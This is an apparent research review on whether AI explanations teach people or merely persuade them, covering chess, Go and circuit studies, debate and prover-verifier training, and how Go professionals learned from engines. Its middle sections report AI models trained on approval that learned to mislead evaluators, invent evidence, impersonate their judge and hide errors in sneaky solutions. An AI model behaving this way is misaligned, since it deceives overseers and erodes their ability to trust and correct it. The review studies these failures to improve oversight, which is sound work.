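The main experiment had 90 participants from a crowdsourcing site. The researchers analysed the 58 who had done neither very well nor very badly on a first test, 29 from each of two groups. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the correct answers. One group also saw the program's rules, in words and pictures, applied to each position. On a second test, this group did better than the other at two-move wins but no better at one-move wins. At three-move wins, the group did worse than it had before reading the explanations.

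Ai and colleagues think an explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and if using it is easier than working out the answer directly. An immediate win is easy to see, so a rule for finding one saves no effort. The three-move rule, in full, has seven parts. The researchers estimated from participants' descriptions of their strategies that people in this group could take in about two. Someone who remembers only the first part of the rule will make a single threat and may have no follow-up.

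The evidence that explanations can do harm is limited. The second test reused the positions from the first, rotated and flipped, and took place in the same session. Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect in either direction. But the result is a reason for caution about approving strategies like move 37 after reading explanations of them, since a plan that experts have overlooked is more likely to be long and complicated than to resemble the two-move win.

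### High ratings for explanations that taught little

Experts wrote by hand the templates used to present the rules in the Island Game to players. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to replace this work with language models. One program learned a strategy as logical rules, several language models turned the rules into plain English, and three language models judged the results.

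The strategy was a way to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspect parts as evenly as it can. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would give compared with the best test available.

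After training on circuits, 144 people answered new questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so a person who had learned the principle could apply it to the pipes and the list. Forty had learned only from examples and feedback, 62 had also read the language models' explanations, and 42 had read short explanations by experts. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

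The judgments of the language models used as judges had not predicted this. They favored the generated explanations over the handwritten templates from earlier studies, including those for the Island Game, which had helped people find two-move wins. The judgments favored depth and detail, and apparently did not account for how hard a long explanation is to use.

The experts' short explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those who had read the explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. But this subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

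People's own ratings may be no better a guide. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two basic chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants first solved up to ten practice puzzles with an assistant that recommended the right move after a mistake. They then solved up to five test puzzles without it.

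One group received only the recommended moves. Another also received explanations that added nothing to the recommendation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third received useful explanations instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

The researchers scored each puzzle as 1/√(moves × seconds), so a player who needed two moves and 30 seconds scored 0.129. The group with useful explanations did about as well on the test as in practice, with averages of 0.129 and 0.126. The group with empty explanations dropped from 0.130 to 0.102, and the group with none from 0.119 to 0.110. Yet on the questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the assistant had explained. The questionnaire alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer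 the useful explanations to the empty ones.

The test results are less clear than these averages suggest. Players given useful explanations scored higher than those given empty ones, and the difference was statistically significant, but they did not score significantly higher than players given no explanation. Shymanski and his co-authors discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. The remaining 208 came from only 70 people, so they are not independent. Because the score combines speed with accuracy, a player who found the right moves slowly could score the same as one who guessed quickly. Only about 30 people in each group answered the questionnaire, so it could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

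### Descriptions that players could read during the game

People's play improved most clearly in a study that let them keep the explanation. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), the engine Stockfish worked out the best moves in a puzzle against the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. The language model o3 then described this plan in a few sentences.

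Thirty university students, most with an online chess rating, played 30 puzzles from a children's book of tactics. They had no help with ten puzzles, the book's solution for another ten, and o3's description for the rest. The score was Stockfish's estimate of the student's winning chances at the end. Perfect play would have averaged 0.722.

| | Opponent makes the strongest reply | Opponent makes whichever of three replies the student handles worst |
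|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of description helped. Descriptions by o3 helped slightly more than the book's solutions when the opponent played as expected, and slightly less when the opponent could choose an awkward reply. Performance against awkward replies is closer to a test of understanding, because a player who understands a plan should be able to adapt it.

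The description stayed on the screen throughout the puzzle and usually contained the correct moves. In one puzzle, o3's description included which piece the queen should capture and what to play after each reply, although it called that piece a pawn when it was a knight. Some of the gain must have come from telling students what to play. A comparison group given only a list of the moves would have shown how much the reasons added, and a second set of puzzles without descriptions would have shown whether anyone had learned.

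Cui and colleagues also let o3 play the puzzles. Against the awkward replies, o3 gained more from its own descriptions than from the book's, while the students gained more from the book's. Language models are cheaper to recruit than students but are an unreliable substitute for them in this kind of test.

### A score for whether an idea carries over

An explanation of one move teaches something general only if its idea also applies to other positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes an automatic test for this. A language model compares a good move with a weaker one and has to express the difference as a motif, a property that any position either has or lacks. The model writes the motif as a short computer program so the researchers can check for it in any position.

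The test uses 100 positions from games between masters. From each position, Stockfish continues the game in several plausible ways after a good move and after a weaker one. Positions that follow the good move and keep its advantage are positives, and positions that follow the weaker move are negatives. The model is given four of each. Its motif should then be true of eight other positives and false of eight other negatives.

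A motif could pass this test for a trivial reason. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true after one move and false after the other, although the pawn has little to do with who is winning. Press and Golubev therefore add eight nearby negatives. To make one, they follow the good move along the same line as a positive, then replace a late move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks almost the same as the positive, and the pawn is still on d6. Since the advantage is gone, a motif that is still true there has not captured the reason for it. A motif's final score is the lowest of its success rates on the three groups.

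Leading language models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for motifs. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3%. One of Fable 5's motifs required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5. It was true of every nearby negative and scored zero.

The researchers then had the models collect general ideas, or motifs, before explaining any particular move, using a method they call BinProp. The model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it holds in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps a motif if the gap between the two rates is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. The model receives the result and tries again, 100 times in all. To explain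 a move, the program picks up to three motifs from this collection that fit the example positions and have large gaps.

This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, and all eight models improved at chess. They also improved at Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. In draughts, Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

A score of 29.6% is low. A rule that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35%, since it would get half the boards right overall and just under three out of eight in its worst group. Real motifs tend to give the same answer for similar boards, so a slightly fairer comparison is a rule that tossed one coin per group, which would average 12.5%. Fable 5's original 3.1% is below both figures, because the features it picked out in the positives were usually also present in the nearby negatives. BinProp largely corrects this, but its motifs still fail on many new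 positions.

The score seems to reflect useful chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple programs that judged positions using ten motifs each, and the programs whose motifs had higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better. But the score applies to the motif's code. A separate step turns the code into sentences, and the score doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow them. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced pawn of one's own or an attack on the king, provided several other conditions hold. A person may find such a rule as hard to use as the three-move rule in the Island Game, even though a computer can check it instantly.

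The score also doesn't measure immediate usefulness. A description that lists the right moves for one puzzle can improve play in that puzzle without containing an idea that applies to other puzzles. Press and Golubev adapted Cui and colleagues' method to their own test, with Fable 5 writing the descriptions, and the method scored only 2.4%.

Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting. They saw two positions and two explanations by the same model, without knowing which method had produced which, and chose the one that better explained why a position favoured one side. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. On questions where every player agreed, they preferred BinProp's in 74.6% of choices, but there were only 71 of these and the interval was wider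 (48.4% to 94.7%). Two players judging the same question agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This is modest evidence that strong players prefer the new explanations, but it doesn't show that they learned from them, because nobody tested their chess afterwards. In the study of forks and pins, online workers rated useful and empty explanations about equally. Titled players should be much better judges, but they already know most of the ideas, so an explanation may seem good to them because it reminds them of something familiar.

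Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit. They found three motifs that hold after the move but not after any of KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. This may be a coincidence. The collection that Claude Opus 5 built for Go has 35 motifs, and if each were true of half of all positions at random, about two would hold after move 37 but not after any of the three alternatives. To show that the motifs explain the move, researchers would have to find that they hold in other positions where a similar shoulder hit succeeds, and don't hold where it fails.

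### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Press and Golubev do not claim that their motifs are the reasons Stockfish chose its moves. Stockfish searched millions of positions and evaluated them with a neural network, while BinProp analyzes only the positions that result from the moves. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the choice. An explanation that isn't faithful can still be useful if it makes a true point about chess.

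An explanation can be faithful without being useful. The explanations in the Island Game were faithful by design because they put the program's own rules into words, but the one for three-move wins made people play worse.

A player who wants to improve needs only a useful explanation, because she can check the idea on the board. An overseer's needs depend on what she is approving. To approve a single method, such as one pawn sacrifice, she needs true reasons why it works, whether or not the engine used them. To decide whether to trust the engine's next recommendation, she needs the engine's own reasons.

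The coach's flawed engine, for example, overrates attacks along open files. Suppose the explanation for its sacrifice is that the opponent's king cannot castle in time, which is true in this position. The coach will expect the engine to stop recommending the sacrifice once the opponent can castle, but it won't. She could discover this by changing the position so that the opponent can castle and checking whether the engine still recommends the sacrifice. If it does, the explanation was not faithful, even if nobody shaped it to please her.

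### Known tactics and new strategies

These experiments differ in how well they measured learning and in whether there was anything new to learn.

| Study | What people studied | Test without the explanation | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, Island Game | Noughts and crosses in disguise | Yes | Same examples without reasons |
| Ai and colleagues, circuits | Dividing the suspects in half | Yes | Same examples without reasons |
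| Shymanski and colleagues | Forks and pins | Yes | Moves without reasons, and empty reasons |
| Cui and colleagues | Tactics from a children's book | No | No description or moves |
| Press and Golubev | Explanations of engine moves | No test of learning | None |
| AlphaZero study with grandmasters | Concepts that human games seem to lack | Yes, but no verbal explanations | None |

Only the grandmaster study tried to teach something that experts might not have known. The first four studies taught strategies people had long understood. Press and Golubev's motifs are also mostly standard ideas, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or an advanced pawn. This is partly because their method keeps whatever separates winning positions from losing ones, whether or not players already know it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a verbal explanation can teach people a strategy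 that was new to experts.

Known tactics are much easier to work with, because researchers can write the explanations themselves or check the ones a model writes. Ai and colleagues did this for the circuits and rejected some highly rated explanations that contained a critical error. Nobody can check an explanation of a strategy that nobody understands. If learners then failed the test, the explanation might have been wrong, or correct but too long for people to use.

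Researchers could still run such a test with the published AlphaZero positions. One group of players would study the moves alone, a second would study them with empty explanations, and a third would study them with explanations written by a language model. All three groups would take the same test that day and again a month later. About 17 players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one standard deviation, which is how much the experts' explanations helped the stronger learners in the circuit study. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 64 per group. The players would not all have to be grandmasters, because an idea that is new to grandmasters is new to other strong players too.

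## Explanations from a system that is rewarded for approval

In the experiments on chess and circuits, readers' approval of the strategy had no consequences, whereas an AI system may need an overseer's approval for its own method. If training rewards approval, it reinforces whatever explanations win approval, including misleading ones that the overseer can't detect.

Suppose a language model explains the chess engine's moves, and the developers reward it when coaches accept the recommendations. The engine proposes the early pawn sacrifice in a position where the opponent can castle on the next move. The coach rejects the sacrifice if the explanation mentions castling, but accepts it if the explanation mentions only the open file. Training will make the model more likely to omit information that would lead coaches to reject a move, even if the developers don't intend to deceive them and the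 model has no goal of doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it. They would let the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation belongs to the same step as the action it defends, so the agent can be rewarded immediately for a misleading one.

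### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly.

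One model in the study answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

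| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The question-answering models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote but were still wrong.

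Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Before training, readers approved 41.0% of wrong answers. If they approved 80% of correct ones, a correct answer was about twice as likely as a wrong one to be approved. After training, they approved 65.1% of wrong answers, so a correct answer could be at most about 1.5 times as likely to be approved, even if readers approved every correct answer.

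The programming result is less surprising than the other two because the training targeted a known human shortcut. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. In the question-answering task, the models found the shortcuts themselves. Evaluators with more than three minutes might have caught more errors, but people overseeing long tasks or many tasks will often be short of time too.

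Later studies found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) on one of the study's benchmarks.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve hard mathematics problems, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its answers were right. The reward was the share of eight verdicts in the solver's favour. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments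 shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

A person would probably notice if a solver posed as its own examiner in its solution, so this trick is weak evidence about human overseers. But it shows how far a solver can stray from the task when it is rewarded only for a weaker judge's approval.

### Adding a critic

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue in front of a judge who is less capable than either. They hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones.

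Kenton and colleagues tested a simple form of debate. The solver writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model with different instructions, writes a short objection. The weaker judge reads both and decides whether the answer is right. If the solver receives a reward of *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*, and training improves both. The solver no longer gains by hiding a flaw if the critic can find it and the judge can recognise it.

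With debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, but fell with ordinary training. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

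The critic can learn to mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think this happens by default unless developers restrict the players. They limited critics to between 50 and 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

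Kenton and colleagues also trained critics on the correct answers. The critics could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An AI system may therefore detect that a method is flawed and still fail to convince its overseer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models, without training them, on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than when it heard only from the solver. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to take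 its objections on trust instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions are easy to test before relying on a debate.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a solver model write many answers to each problem and picked the ones a weak judge liked best. On some programming problems, picking more selectively made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's method puts much less pressure on the solver than full training does, so its solver may not have learned to get past a fixed critic.

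### Human judges of AI debates

The evidence on human judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a little-known technology was true, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate was clearly better than a single advocate, but accuracy after debate was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

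Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway the judges. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story with a known solution. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit people's attachment to the first information they hear. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

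Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so average rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training against a judge also selects for arguments that persuade it, so the filtered debates are a reasonable model of the danger.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another remedy is to reward the AI for solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

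The researchers then trained a strong model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, training rewards it for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, training rewards it for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

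The sneaky solutions from each round become training examples for the verifier in the next, so the verifier gradually becomes harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although the training involved no people. By the end, people could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions, and more of the answers were right.

The prover still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the original accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. The gap was wider in their own replication with smaller models, at 22.3% against 57.0%.

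Kim and Lee avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. During training, the translator earns more reward for a convincing solution if the solver was right and less if it was wrong. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the final accuracy was 56.9%. But Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people, so nobody knows whether they are easier for a human overseer to check.

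The translator's argument may also differ from the reasoning that led the solver to its answer, so even a valid argument gives the overseer little reason to trust the solver's next answer.

### Debating a move like move 37

Debate works well for the flawed pawn sacrifice. The critic says that the opponent can castle, and the coach confirms this by looking at the board for a few seconds, without having to find the flaw herself.

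Move 37 is much harder to debate. Its defender could show a line of play in which the stone connects several weak groups, and the critic could show one in which the territory given up by the move decides the game. Both lines may be sound play. To weigh them, the judge has to know which kind of continuation is more typical, and people could not judge that in 2016. A defender rewarded for approval would also learn to pick the most favourable lines, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to pick favourable evidence.

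In theory, the debaters need not show every continuation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises a proof by Irving and his co-authors that perfect debaters could let a judge with limited computing power settle a very large class of problems. The critic attacks the part of a claim that seems weakest, the defender answers, and they continue until the judge can check what remains. In Go, this amounts to playing the game out from the disputed move, and one game would be enough if both sides played perfectly.

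Real programs make mistakes, so one game is weak evidence of whether a move was good. If move 37 gave AlphaGo a 52% chance of beating an equal opponent and the best ordinary move gave it 50%, researchers would need about 9,800 games after each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The games could show which move was better, but not why. The two players might also share a blind spot, as KataGo and other engines did.

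Dishonest debaters can exploit this difficulty. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many parts and hides the error in one that is too hard to refute. An honest case for move 37, built from many small judgements about positions, could look the same to a judge.

A newer design, prover-estimator debate, addresses this by having one AI estimate the probability that each part is true. The other then picks the part where it thinks the estimate is most wrong. Guan and Hou trained two small language models this way on reading questions and found that the models did not learn to reason truthfully. They attribute the failure to how such models learn rather than to their size, but each model had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

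Prover-verifier training has a different limitation, which is that it needs correct answers during training to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. In Go, the results of games can serve a similar purpose, but there may be no such answers for a thirty-year policy. When several methods would work, the training also favours those that a weak verifier can check, so it would steer a Go program away from moves like move 37, much as MONA would. A separate translator would let the program keep the move, but the translator could honestly convince a verifier only if a short, checkable argument for the move exists.

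### Understanding, justified trust or persuasion

When more overseers approve of a method after reading an AI's explanation, they may understand the method better, they may have gained good reason to trust the system, or the explanation may simply have persuaded them. Approval rates alone don't show which of these happened. Researchers could find out by varying one factor at a time and checking whether approval changes.

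| What researchers change | Better understanding | Justified trust | Mere persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound method becomes a flawed one | Approval falls | Little change | Little change |
| The system's record becomes worse | Little change | Approval falls | Little change |
| Plain wording becomes persuasive rhetoric | Little change | Little change | Approval rises |

Real overseers will often show a mixture. Someone who understands part of a method may rely on the system's record for the rest.

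Liu and colleagues found that changing the wording had some persuasive effect. Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' approval of correct and incorrect outputs and found that the evaluators became worse at telling them apart. Neither study tested justified trust, which would require showing people the same explanation alongside accurate records from a reliable system and from an unreliable one.

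Carro and colleagues came closest to testing understanding. After some debates, they asked people about a different but related claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as evidence that the benefit carries over. But the difference was not statistically significant (reported *p* = 1.0), so the experiment does not show that people learned anything they could apply elsewhere.

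Researchers first need unfamiliar strategies whose quality they know. Old games played by engines could provide them. Some moves that baffled experts at the time now look excellent to several stronger engines, and others, like AlphaGo's 79th move in game 4 against Lee Sedol, were errors. A language model could argue as persuasively as possible for every move. Players who didn't recognise the games would judge each move before and after reading the argument, then judge new positions without help. If they accepted more of the good moves and fewer of the errors, and did better on the new positions, the arguments would have improved their understanding. If they accepted more of both, they would have been persuaded or have come to trust the model, and changing the track record they were shown for the model would help to distinguish the two.

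## How professional Go players learned from AI

Professional Go offers unusually good data on how experts adopt methods they did not invent. Databases hold the moves of most major games, and an engine can grade each move. Tournament rules ban players from consulting engines during play, so anything professionals have learned from engines has to show in the moves they make without help. Researchers can compare millions of these moves from before and after AlphaGo.

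### AlphaGo's moves and Leela Zero's analysis

Before 2016, professionals learned by replaying strong players' games and debating them with colleagues. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, they studied its games the same way. They could see moves like move 37, but had to guess the purpose of those moves and how AlphaGo would have answered other replies. Leela Zero, an open-source engine released on 25 October 2017, let them analyse any position they entered. It shows several candidate moves, each with an estimated chance of winning and a predicted sequence of following moves.

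Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared the effects of the two events on 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and estimate the player's winning chances after both. They call the difference the Human-AI Gap:

gap = *V*(engine's move) − *V*(player's move),

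where *V* is the chance of winning in per cent. If the engine's move would leave a player with a 54% chance and her own move leaves her with 50%, the gap is four points. The average was about 3.5.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 of an average game's 216. The gap stayed at its pre-AlphaGo level from each player's 51st move to the 140th.

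Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned from AI only once they could observe its reasoning as well as its actions. The timing fits, but AlphaGo and Leela Zero also differed in other ways. AlphaGo left players a limited collection of games to study, whereas Leela Zero let them analyse their own games every evening, including the mistakes they made most often. An engine that showed only its top move for any position they chose might have helped nearly as much. By the time Leela Zero was released, professionals had also had 19 months to study AlphaGo's games, and some of what they learned from them may have shown up late. Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, seems to have learned from it much sooner. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, he said the matches made him see the game "completely differently", and his world ranking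 shot up.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson connects the 2021 result to a theory of apprenticeship, though he is not sure he believes the explanation. In this account, people learn easily by watching someone work but can't see the thinking involved, and a display of the engine's analysis makes some of it visible.

The display lets a player explore what would have happened if she had played differently, the kind of question central to Grimm's account of understanding. She can enter her own move in place of the engine's, see the estimate drop by eight points, and follow the sequence that exploits her mistake. The numbers and sequences come from the search that chose the move, so they are closer to the engine's actual reasons than an explanation a language model writes afterwards. But they are only evaluations and examples, so the player has to find the principle that connects them herself.

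The estimates are most useful where calculation isn't enough. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who says a top player can read two long sequences to the end and still not know which resulting position is better. Morse thinks engines are far ahead of people in judging such positions, but that the best player, Shin Jin-seo, reads sequences about as well as KataGo. He also says KataGo became a better teaching tool than earlier engines because it estimates the final margin in points, and people judge a game by counting points.

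### Players on military service

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the armed forces before they are 29. While serving, professionals live on a base, play at most one tournament match a month, and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. Shin and colleagues compared them with players who were not serving and estimated how each group's gap changed from month to month, allowing for differences between individual players. Among the players with access to engines, the gap was significantly smaller in most months after Leela Zero's release. Among the soldiers, it differed significantly from the starting level in only one month, April 2018.

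This rules out explanations that would also have applied to soldiers, such as a quirk in how Leela Zero grades recent games. But besides losing access to engines, the soldiers missed most of their matches, their training partners and the conversations in which other professionals worked out the new openings. Any of these could keep a player from improving. Few professionals serve at one time and each plays little, so the monthly estimates for soldiers are imprecise, and a modest improvement could easily have missed significance. It would help to know whether the soldiers caught up after their discharge, and how quickly.

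### Younger players gained more

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) graded 749,190 moves by professionals from several countries, the first thirty of each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when Leela, an older program, adopted a learning method like AlphaGo's. Before then, a professional's opening move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a 30% reduction.

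The improvement built up slowly. The researchers' estimates imply a gain of about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the release and about 1.3 points by the end of 2019. One would expect years of study to produce a gradual rise, but the slow pace makes it hard to say which 2017 release mattered most.

No record exists of which players studied with engines, so Choi and colleagues used age and nationality as rough proxies. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where players adopted engines more slowly. The researchers found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than any professional. These comparisons make study with strong engines the most likely cause of the improvement.

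These studies used Leela Zero to evaluate players who had also learned from it, so copying its mistakes would have raised their scores. Game results don't have this problem. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. But Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves explain only about 19% of this increase. The rest may have come from better play later in the game, or from older opponents' decline with age.

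### New corner patterns and less variety

Go players have long relied on joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, traced these patterns through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular patterns before 2017 quickly lost popularity. The pattern that replaced them as the most popular had hardly ever appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7% of the patterns professionals played. By the engine's estimates, the new patterns also leave the two sides closer to even than the old ones did.

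Variety fell sharply at the same time. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total for about 15 years, then as much as 37%. The chance that two patterns picked at random are the same, calculated as the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals played, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth played. Choi and colleagues suggest that an engine does not explain why a pattern is good, so players need great skill to work out the reason and to play well afterwards. Shin, Kim and Kim had said that the same kind of engine reveals its reasoning. The two teams agree about what the engine shows, but differ over whether win rates and sequences of moves count as reasons. The top players' heavier use of the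 patterns doesn't show which team is right, since those players may just spend more time with engines.

Professionals also began to play the standard patterns faster, saving time for later in the game. This looks like memorization, although a player who understands a position well can also move quickly.

### Understanding or memorization

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether players had done more than memorize. They used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then improved after 2016 and 2017.

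After 2017, players also tended to depart from known sequences earlier. The researchers measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in the database. These new moves had once lost about 0.6 points more than familiar ones, but the difference was less than 0.1 points after superhuman engines arrived.

The researchers found that players improved even where they could not repeat memorized engine moves, so they had learned more than the moves themselves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves got better, as did the replies players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had become unique by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, treating them as moves people already knew. The trend towards earlier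 novelty hardly changed, so players were not just repeating new moves from those games.

A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests would suit chess better. Chess players memorize whole positions, whereas Go players memorize sequences for one corner or side at a time, and early in the game these areas barely affect one another. Two players can therefore reach a new board position while playing every corner from memory. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the position was new by move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorized in their local setting. Departing from the engine's first choice is also weak evidence, because an opening position often has more than ten moves that an engine rates about equally, and professionals know many of them, along with the replies.

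This is a strong objection to any test that treats a new board as an unfamiliar problem. Even 600,000 engine moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, too few to cover many of the ways to combine four corners. The objection also explains how professionals' play could become more novel and less varied at the same time, since a few corner patterns can be combined into many new boards.

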